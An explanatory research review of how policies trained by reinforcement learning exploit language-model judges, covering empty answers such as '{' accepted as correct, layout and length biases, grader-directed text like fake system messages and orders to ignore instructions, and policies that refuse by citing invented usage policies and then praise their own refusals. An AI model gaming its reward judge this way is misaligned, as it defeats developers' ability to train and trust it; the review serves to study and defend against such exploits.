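# How policies exploit generative reward models in reinforcement learning, and how output-format constraints limit it

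## How a policy is trained against a judge that writes its verdict

A generative reward model is a language model that grades another language model's output by writing its verdict as text. Developers use such models in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts tasks. The grader, called the judge, writes a verdict on each attempt, usually a yes or a no, and this verdict becomes the reward. The training algorithm then makes high-reward attempts more likely.

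The training algorithm updates the policy using only the reward. If the judge wrongly accepts some kind of response, such as an empty one, the same training that teaches the policy to solve problems will instead teach it to produce these responses, which are called exploits.

### One training step

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy of 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems with whole-number answers. Their set-up is about as plain as these runs get. Each step goes like this:

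1. The training program draws 32 problems, the prompts.
2. The policy writes eight responses to each, 256 in all. It samples every word at random from its own probabilities, so the eight responses to one problem differ.
3. The judge reads the problem, the known correct answer and the policy's answer, and writes a verdict. A few lines of code find the verdict in the judge's text and turn it into a reward: 1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection.
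4. The algorithm compares each reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same problem. The result is the advantage, a number that sets how strongly to reinforce or discourage that response.
5. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. Tokens (words or pieces of words) from responses with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens from the others less so.

The next step starts from the changed policy. In each run, Lyu and colleagues trained for 300 steps, or 76,800 graded responses, with the judge as the only source of reward.

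A response that the policy never samples can't earn a reward, even if the judge would wrongly score it highly. Once the judge has written a verdict, the training loop doesn't check it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm used here, acknowledges that training methods of this family rely fully on the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that the signal is reliable on complex tasks.

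Every sampled response needs its own call to the judge. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), these calls took up most of the training time, and the paper recommends using a judge that needs less compute during training. As a result, the judge that grades tens of thousands of responses is often not the best one available.

### Why a program cannot always check the answer

One alternative to a judge model is a rule-based checker, which is code that compares the policy's final answer with the reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on maths responses in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, because people and models write the same quantity in many ways. Hand-written rules often fail to match an angle of 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes.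 The share of correct answers rejected reached 22% on the most challenging of the four datasets, and it grew as the models writing the answers got stronger.

These errors make training less effective. When Huang and colleagues had a small judge recheck the answers the checker had rejected, the trained policy averaged 57.3% on a set of maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the checker alone.

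Rule-based checking is less reliable when answers are not short numbers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of maths problems from real exams had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. For exam questions drawn from many subjects, the figure was 45.4%. The reference answers in the paper's maths test sets averaged between 34 and 54 words and often included reasoning, whereas those in GSM8K, a standard set of school problems, are one word long. Language models are useful as judges because they can usually tell whether two fifty-word explanations agree, which string comparison cannot do.

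### Kinds of judge

The scalar reward model, an older kind of learned grader than the judge that writes, is a language model with an added output that returns one number instead of text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) shows what writing can add with an example. A man cancels a $60 cable package and takes three streaming services at $10 a month each, two of them with a 20% discount. The solution being graded misses the word "each" and counts $8 for the discounted pair instead of $16, so it gets the wrong saving. The scalar model scored it 0.999 out of 1. The judge that writes checked the solution step by step, wrote out the correct charge for the pair, marked the step as incorrect and ended with "No".

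Zhang and colleagues also used a trained judge to pick the best of several solutions to school maths problems, which raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. This is strong evidence that a judge can select good solutions, but weaker evidence that it can provide a reliable reward for training, because the model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, while a policy in training changes in response to the verdicts.

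Another model related to the judge is the discriminative verifier. Zhang and colleagues use the term for models that return a score, while Huang and colleagues use it for xVerify, a model trained to output only a label, correct or incorrect, with no reasoning before it. The second sense is more useful here. Such verifiers can be hard to distinguish from judges. Su and colleagues told a general-purpose language model to output only 0 or 1, but it still counts as a judge because it follows a written instruction and was not built as a classifier.

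Judges also differ in what they get to read. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the common case as a function

$$J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

where q is the question, a* the reference answer and o the policy's output. The judge has to decide whether o agrees with a*, which is largely a reading task. Without a* it has to work out for itself whether the solution holds. Su and colleagues consider that much harder, about as hard as finding the first mistake in an argument. With expert-written references, they found that a large open model and GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly on which responses were correct (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was above 0.86). For tasks with no single right answer, developers can give the judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* does.

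What a judge writes comes in three forms, and Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained one judge of each form from the same 14-billion-parameter model, all of them working without a reference answer:

- a final verdict only, yes or no;
- a verdict of correct or incorrect on every step of the solution, then a final verdict;
- the same, with a written reason before the verdict on each step.

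Judges that mark steps are process reward models, but the reward need not depend on those marks. In the simplest scheme that Rahman and colleagues tried, only the final verdict set the reward. The marks could still influence that verdict, because a language model writes from left to right and the verdict depends on everything written before it.

### From verdicts to advantages

The algorithm in all this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For a group of responses to one prompt with rewards r, *DeepSeekMath* defines the advantage of response i as

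$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and gives that same number to every token in the response.

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a difficult math problem. Seven are genuine attempts that reach wrong answers, and the judge rejects them with a reward of 0. The eighth is just "{", and the judge accepts it with a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so "{" gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.5, and each genuine attempt gets about −0.35. The update makes "{" much more likely and the genuine attempts slightly less likely. A correct solution in place of "{" would have received the same advantage, because the formula uses only the rewards.

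With rewards of 0 and 1 the whole calculation depends on q, the share of the group that the judge accepts. The mean is q and the variance is 8q(1 − q)/7, so in a group of eight an accepted response gets

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

which is the form that Lyu and colleagues use. At q = 0.64 it comes to about 0.7. For whole numbers of accepted responses the values are:

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
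|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.21 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | n/a |

A rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one, so an exploit is reinforced most on prompts where few other answers are accepted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages wherever nearly all or nearly none of the answers are correct. If the judge accepts seven exploits in a group of eight and rejects the one honest attempt, the honest attempt gets an advantage of −2.47.

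When the judge accepts all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Once a policy produces nothing but an accepted exploit, the reward therefore stops reinforcing the exploit, but it doesn't discourage it either.

Published figures differ slightly depending on how the standard deviation is calculated. The formula above divides the summed squares by 7, one less than the group size. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the full group size, which would change the 2.47 to 2.65 but keep the responses in the same order.

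The advantage then scales the update. GRPO multiplies it by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to remove the incentive to change the probability by much in one update. Lyu and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. Many runs also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, though theirs did not. An exploit therefore has to be rewarded repeatedly before it dominates.

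### Reward hacking, true reward and false positives

To tell whether a run is going wrong, researchers need the true reward, which is the score a response would get from a trusted check that plays no part in training the policy. Lyu and colleagues used a hidden program that compared the policy's final answer with the reference, and it agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each saved version of the policy. Most projects have no such score for each response, as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes, and rely on later tests or anecdote. A team with an exact check that was easy to run would train on it instead of a judge.

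In reward hacking, a policy raises the judge's reward through exploits while the true reward stalls or falls. This pattern predates judges that write verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against scalar reward models and found that the score from a trusted "gold" model rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

Some papers define hacking more narrowly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats rising reward with falling correctness as the sign of hacking, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also requires the true reward to decline. One run reported by Huang and colleagues clearly meets this narrower definition. After about 450 iterations, the judge's reward surged and diverged from GPT-4o's grades. Those grades later dropped steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed with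 them.

However, the strict version would miss cases where the policy improves for a while but part of the gain in reward is false. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge earned sharply rising rewards, while its score from a panel of reference judges improved much less and then levelled off. Anyone watching only the judge's reward would have taken the whole gain as progress. The sign to look for is a gap between the two scores that widens during training. A constant gap can appear without any hacking if the judge is equally lenient towards every response.

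The gap comes from the judge's false positives. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong or empty responses that a judge accepts as correct, and it depends heavily on the kind of response. Lyu and colleagues measured it separately for each suspect string by submitting the string as the answer to 471 maths problems and counting acceptances. One of their judges had an accuracy of 0.979 by the usual measure but accepted "{" on 63% of the problems. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely expose this weakness because an ordinary policy almost never answers "{".

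Simple code can detect some exploits from the structure of the response. A format check uses such code to set the reward to zero when a response lacks the required structure. Rahman and colleagues, for example, required exactly one marked answer section, exactly one boxed result and nothing after the answer. They multiplied the judge's verdict by 1 if the response complied and by 0 if it did not.

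## Empty answers that judges accept as correct

In the most extreme cases of reward hacking, the policy stops answering the question at all. Zhao and colleagues ran into this while training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was ten times as large and could see the reference answers. Partway through, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. After training, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 other questions from the same dataset. For 94% of them its entire response was "Thought Process:", and for another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge scored these responses as about 90% correct. (The paper also names "Solution" as one of the strings the policy fell back on, though it is missing from the list of final responses.)

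As the responses shrank, the KL divergence surged. This number measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. For a policy that gives the same response every time, it works out as

$$\text{KL} = \ln \frac{1}{p}$$

where p is the probability that the starting model would have given that response. Suppose the starting model would have written "Thought Process:" and stopped there once in 100,000 attempts. The KL divergence is then ln 100,000, or about 11.5. Zhao and colleagues did penalise drift, but with a weight of 0.01 the penalty in this example comes to only about 0.12, while each accepted response earned 1.

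The training algorithm was REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, so this kind of collapse doesn't depend on how GRPO calculates advantages. Whether a given run collapses is partly a matter of chance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Li that repeated the same training with ten random seeds. On MATH, a set of high-school problems, five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, and the collapse was locked in within about 170 steps. One run without a collapse therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy use a Qwen model.

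### How often judges accept each string

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested whether other judges had the same weakness. They chose ten strings:

- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon;
- "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution";
- the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution".

They submitted each string as the response to every question in five benchmarks, about 18,000 questions in all. Three benchmarks contain maths problems: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH, and AIME (olympiad-level problems from 1983 to 2024). The other two cover general subjects. The general-purpose judges received the question, the response and the reference answer, and had to output YES or NO with no explanation. Their instructions were to output NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. None of the ten strings contains an answer, so every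 YES is a false positive.

The table gives false-positive rates in per cent for seven of the judges. General-Verifier is a small model trained specifically to compare answers.

| Judge | ":" on MATH | "Thought process:" on MATH | Average, all strings and benchmarks | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 91.7 | 88.7 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.6 | 87.8 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
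| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6 | 24.2 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.6 | 23.8 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 8.3 | 55.2 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

For training, the last column matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one string that the judge accepts. General-Verifier looks fairly safe on average, but on AIME it accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. On MATH it accepted a blank space on 67% of problems and a full stop on 1.3%. A developer could not have told from the strings themselves which ones to worry about.

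The rates also vary by subject, and the pattern differs between judges. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the ten strings less than 1% of the time on one of the general benchmarks and 28% of the time on AIME. GPT-4o accepted them most often on easy arithmetic (21.5%) and least often on AIME (3.6%). A test on one dataset can therefore miss a weakness that shows up on another.

A judge's size and its agreement with people are also poor predictors of how often it accepts empty answers. On ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did (a kappa of 0.88 against 0.80), but it accepted the empty strings about five times as often. When Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts hardly agreed with the human ones (a kappa of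 0.10). The false-positive rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Blocking the ten strings wouldn't solve the problem, because near variants also work. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to the English openers. GPT-4o accepted one of the texts they found, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

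### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues trained a model specifically to judge answers, and it failed in a similar way. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They had it grade genuine attempts at maths problems several times each, kept the gradings that matched GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them.

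The judge improved on the usual measures. Huang and colleagues tested it on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted as correct, since these were the only ones it would grade in training. Its recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

This judge's reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 iterations. By then the policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or a long string of random characters. Even its best saved version averaged only 55.6% on the maths benchmarks, hardly better than with the rule-based checker alone and below the 57.3% reached with the original judge.

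The failure recurred on two other datasets. On a second set of maths problems, the two rewards had diverged by step 400, and the policy's best score was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for a policy trained with the checker alone. On science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly below its score of 36.4% before training.

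*Gaia2* (2026), a paper presenting a benchmark for AI agents, describes a reinforcement learning experiment on search tasks in which an agent needs to write only one piece of text to succeed. The agent learned to fill that text with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong results. Adding a check on the text's style stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments.

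### Thirteen kinds of bad answer

To see how far the problem extended, Huang and colleagues built a larger test from 471 maths problems and 13 families of bad answers. The families fall into roughly four kinds:

- **No content:** lone symbols, and 1,000 random characters.
- **Bare claims of correctness:** a single word such as "True"; a phrase repeated many times; a claim in another language; a claim that invokes the writer's authority ("As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct"); and a claim followed by an empty explanation.
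- **Text aimed at the grader:** a ready-made verdict, an order to ignore earlier instructions, and a fake system message.
- **Disguises:** a verdict or claim wrapped in web-page markup, in LaTeX (the typesetting code used for maths) or in look-alike letters.

For each problem, they drew one answer at random from each family and recorded how often the judge accepted it. These are some of the results, in per cent:

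| Judge | Lone symbols | Random characters | Claim with empty explanation | Fake system message | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 | 77.9 | 41.6 | 23.7 |
| 1.5B judge before fine-tuning | 23.6 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| 1.5B judge after fine-tuning | 29.5 | 10.6 | 27.6 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
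| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning made the 1.5B judge more accurate on real answers but, on average, easier to fool. One likely reason is that its training examples were all gradings of genuine attempts, with no empty answers such as "{". However, Huang and colleagues showed the fine-tuned judge the question as well as the two answers, while the original judge saw only the answers. Some of the extra false positives may come from that difference rather than the fine-tuning.

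Tests like this one can understate how exploitable a judge is. Fine-tuning halved the judge's acceptance rate for random characters, to 10.6%, but random-looking text was still one of the two exploits that the policy later used. Training reinforces any random-looking strings that the judge accepts, so the policy can learn to produce them far more often than the test's random sampling would.

Lyu and colleagues later trained policies against both versions of this judge. Their small policy almost never wrote such strings unprompted, so they first fine-tuned it on data that included some. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original (0.979 versus 0.933), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. It accepted "Thought process:" on 61%, compared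 with 37%.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't measure its resistance to exploits, so a developer needs a separate test to find out whether it accepts empty answers. The judge still has to be accurate for the policy to learn anything useful from it. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, and judges with 92% or more improved it.

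A high acceptance rate in such a test doesn't guarantee that a policy will hack the judge during training. The original 1.5B judge accepted lone symbols 23.6% of the time, but Huang and colleagues saw no hacking when they trained against it. They suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. An exploit also has to appear in the policy's own samples, so Lyu and colleagues calculate exposure by multiplying the rate at which the exploit appears by the rate at which the judge accepts it.

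### Why a judge would accept "{"

Researchers have proposed two main explanations, and neither covers all the cases.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves, compare the reference answer with their own solution, and output YES when the two match, without properly considering the response. They noticed Claude 4 doing this on some questions, despite instructions to compare the response with the reference, but rarely saw it in other models. As a partial check, they removed the question from the prompt so that judges couldn't solve it. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on GSM8K dropped from 88% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, one of the two general benchmarks, it only fell from 62% to 50%, so something else must also cause false positives there.

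A judge that compares the reference with its own solution should be fooled mostly on questions it can solve. In the paper's table of results, the rates for Qwen2.5-72B fit this, falling from 88% on school arithmetic to 54% on AIME, and o1's fall from 18% to 0.4%. But Claude 4 Sonnet's rise from 5% to 28%, although it is the model that Zhao and colleagues saw solving questions. Llama-3-70B accepted the strings 89% of the time on AIME, and it is unlikely to have solved most of these olympiad problems while writing a single word. Self-solving probably explains the mistakes of only some judges.

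The second explanation, from Huang and colleagues, is that when a judge reasons in writing, the response can steer that reasoning and therefore the verdict. They give two examples from the run that collapsed. In the first, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy wrote "{". The judge wrote that the policy's answer was the set {0.3}, that a set with one element is equivalent to that element, and that the answer was therefore correct. The policy had never written 0.3; the judge had completed its answer using the reference. In the second example, the policy wrote gibberish, which the judge copied into its reasoning and declared equivalent to 2039191 without any argument.

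These transcripts show how reasoning can go wrong, but they don't show that written reasoning is the main cause of the errors. Huang and colleagues point to xVerify, which outputs a label with no reasoning and almost never accepted a bad answer. Its developers also trained it for classification, though, which might explain its resistance. The general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also had to answer without explanation, and several of them accepted empty strings most of the time. When Zhao and colleagues let judges reason and took a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate on GSM8K rose from 13% to 88%, while Qwen2.5-72B's rate on one of the general benchmarks fell from 51% to 5%.

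How often a judge accepts empty answers can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. In Huang and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-72B accepted lone symbols on 0.4% of problems. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it accepted a lone full stop, comma or colon on 77% to 87% of MATH problems. Huang and colleagues' prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, the rates for the three symbols fell to between 2% and 7%. A published false-positive rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a team that changes the prompt has to measure the rate again.

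### Judges released in 2026

Newer models have mostly stopped accepting these strings, with one exception. Lyu and colleagues tested two open models from 2026 on the same 471 problems, using Huang and colleagues' prompt without the question. They submitted one fixed string from each of the 13 families, plus "Thought process:".

Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and it accepted no other empty answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" far less often than the older Qwen2.5-7B did with the same prompt (3.2% of problems versus 86%), but it accepted "{" more often (84.7% versus 69%). It also accepted a fake system message on 0.6% of problems.

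Average acceptance rates can easily hide a single string that a judge often accepts. In Huang and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B accepted lone symbols just 8.3% of the time because the researchers drew the symbol at random from a short list. If a judge accepts "{" on 69% of problems and always rejects the other six symbols on a list of seven, its average is about 10%. Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's acceptance rate can differ from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points.

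Qwen3.8's result is encouraging, but it covers only 14 strings that the researchers chose in advance, and a search can turn up others. In work by Li that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers searched the tokens that each judge was likely to output and found exploits that pushed the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 judge-dataset pairs. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound. When more realistic tokens were added to a response, the rates were between 27.5% and 58% for judges based on Llama, and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

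## Layout, length and tone that sway a judge

Some exploits are harder to spot in a training log than a lone "{" because they look like real answers. They score well through presentation, such as headings and bullet points, extra length, politeness, or a closing sentence that praises the answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. It traces the problem to human raters, who often find complex answers hard to assess and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

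### One run out of sixteen

Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a case found by accident. Su was trying to teach models to decline unanswerable questions, and used GRPO to train four models with four mixtures of rewards each. One of the 16 runs went wrong. It trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. GPT-4o graded each answer against the reference answer, using a long prompt that OpenAI had written for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

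Su also had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions, which never appeared in training. The policy scored around 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% over the next few hundred, while its score on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed this jump, although 11 of them trained at least partly on the same judge's verdicts.

Training on HotpotQA could hardly have taught the policy the answers to unrelated questions, so Su checked how many responses contained the reference answer or its main words. In a fixed sample at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 47 of 150 SimpleQA responses (31.3%), but only 6.7% of the 150 contained the reference answer. About 40 of the 47 accepted responses lacked it. The untrained model had included the reference answer slightly more often (8.0%). On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of responses, and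 16.0% contained the reference answer.

The 95% and the 31.3% come from different snapshots, and Su doesn't explain the gap. The 95% comes from the training curves, which don't include a count of reference answers. The 31.3% is the better measure of the judge's error.

Random grading errors don't explain the gap. When Su repeated the SimpleQA grading five times, GPT-4o accepted 32% to 34% of the responses each time. Across the two datasets, it gave 95% to 97% of responses the same grade in all five rounds. In training, consistent errors keep reinforcing the same behaviour, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many samples.

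The policy's responses had become longer and far more structured. On HotpotQA, 59% of them contained headings and 55% had a made-up section called "Key context". In the other runs, at most 22% contained headings and at most 13% had that section.

### Adding headings to unchanged answers

To test whether the layout was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings, bullet points and other structure to existing responses from several policies without changing the answers. The same judge then graded the reformatted versions. Su later repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the reformatting. The table gives the percentage of responses the judge accepted.

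| Training of Qwen3-4B | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| None | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Policies that had not found the exploit gained about 7 to 13 points when GPT-4o did the reformatting, and 12 to 17 points with GPT-5.

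The reformatting test changes only the layout of a response and keeps the question, the reference, the judge and the policy's answer the same, so the extra acceptances must come from the layout. Comparing two policies can't separate layout from content, because training changes both.

This reasoning assumes that the reformatting model did not change the content. GPT-4o and GPT-5 store many more facts than a model with 4 billion parameters, and either could have corrected errors while reformatting. Such corrections could explain the larger gains with GPT-5 as well as better formatting could. Counting reference answers again after the reformatting would settle the question, but Su reports no such count.

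Su suggests that the HotpotQA-only policy had already found the layout the judge scored highest, so any change would lower its score. Three of the policy's four results fit this explanation. In the fourth, GPT-4o's reformatting raised its SimpleQA score by 10 points, so the policy had probably not fully exploited the judge's bias.

Reformatting also helped the untrained model, so GPT-4o had this weakness before any training started. The exploit appeared in only one of the 12 runs that used GPT-4o's verdicts on HotpotQA, and Su has not seen it since switching to a shorter grading prompt.

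### Longer and more agreeable replies

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversation, and its replies became longer and more agreeable. Another copy of the same model acted as the judge. It compared the policy's reply with the person's real reply and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one point for including all the information in the real reply.

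The policy's reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2 when it could reason before replying, and to about 1.4 when it could not. As a check, Gandhi and colleagues measured the log-probability that each policy gave to the real human replies, where values closer to zero mean better predictions. The untrained model averaged −3.56, and training against the judge lowered this to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it. Two human annotators also compared 100 replies from each policy with the real ones in a blind test. They preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5% of the time and never preferred a reply from either judge-trained policy.

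The exploits included very long replies, repeated confirmation of details from the conversation, needless clarifying questions, several alternative replies in brackets, and word-for-word repetition of recent turns. Many of these are sensible ways to raise a completeness score. A reply that covers five possible topics is more likely to include what the person actually said, and it loses no points for the other four under either criterion.

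Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, but the policy then found others. All of the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. The team had chosen the small judge partly because its scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on both criteria across 100 ordinary samples. As with the empty answers, agreement on ordinary responses did not show how the judge would treat the responses that training produced.

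A more capable judge can still favour length. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, built a system in which an AI agent picks or writes a suitable reward function for each task, such as a program that runs code against tests. They compared it with using GPT-5 as the judge for everything, and report that policies trained with GPT-5 wrote outputs 30% longer than policies that learned partly from rule-based rewards. Their own table of average lengths shows a larger difference:

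| Starting model | Before training | GPT-5 as judge | RLAR | Hand-picked reward for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 153 | 203 | 142 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,064 | 1,462 | 986 | 693 |

Outputs under GPT-5 were 43% and 48% longer than under RLAR. The reported 30% is closer to the increases over the starting models, which were 33% and 37%.

Longer outputs don't prove reward hacking. The Qwen3-8B policy trained with GPT-5 also raised its score on school maths problems from 32% to 92%, measured by a check that ignores length. Llama-3.1-8B improved on those problems but got worse at harder maths and coding. The policies' largest gains in chat quality are hard to interpret because GPT-5 also graded that test.

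### Refusals and self-praise

Some policies earn reward by commenting on their own responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the trusted check, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. When the judges gave a score straight away, the runs followed a familiar pattern in which the judge's reward kept rising while the trusted score began to fall. When the judges reasoned first, the trusted score rose too, so these runs looked healthy by the usual test.

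The responses themselves were bad. The policies had learned to refuse the request by citing a usage policy invented to fit it, then add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This fooled gpt-oss-120b even though Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the grading prompt to stop outputs aimed at high scores. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the default judge of the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Checking a policy with a second, stronger judge is therefore not enough if both judges can be fooled the same way, so someone has to read the responses.

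Milder self-praise appears when the judge uses a rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its responses met the criteria, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. By step 600, the judge gave full marks to all eight responses on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, a response with a real derivation can't score higher than one that merely claims to have it.

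### Planting a known bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding one bias on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

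where J_clean is an ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response, and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed three-part layout. With two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical conversations), this made eight runs.

Six of the eight cases led to reward hacking. In the other two, the policy never adopted the friendly tone on VerInstruct or the three-part layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think this is because such responses are rare in those settings, so the policy had little chance to find the exploit.

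In the other runs, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues compared the starting step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one, so a value of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality.

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
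| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the policy adopted a feature sooner when the odds ratio was higher, probably because training reinforces everything in a good response, including features unrelated to its quality. However, there were only six runs, and several of the odds ratios are close together.

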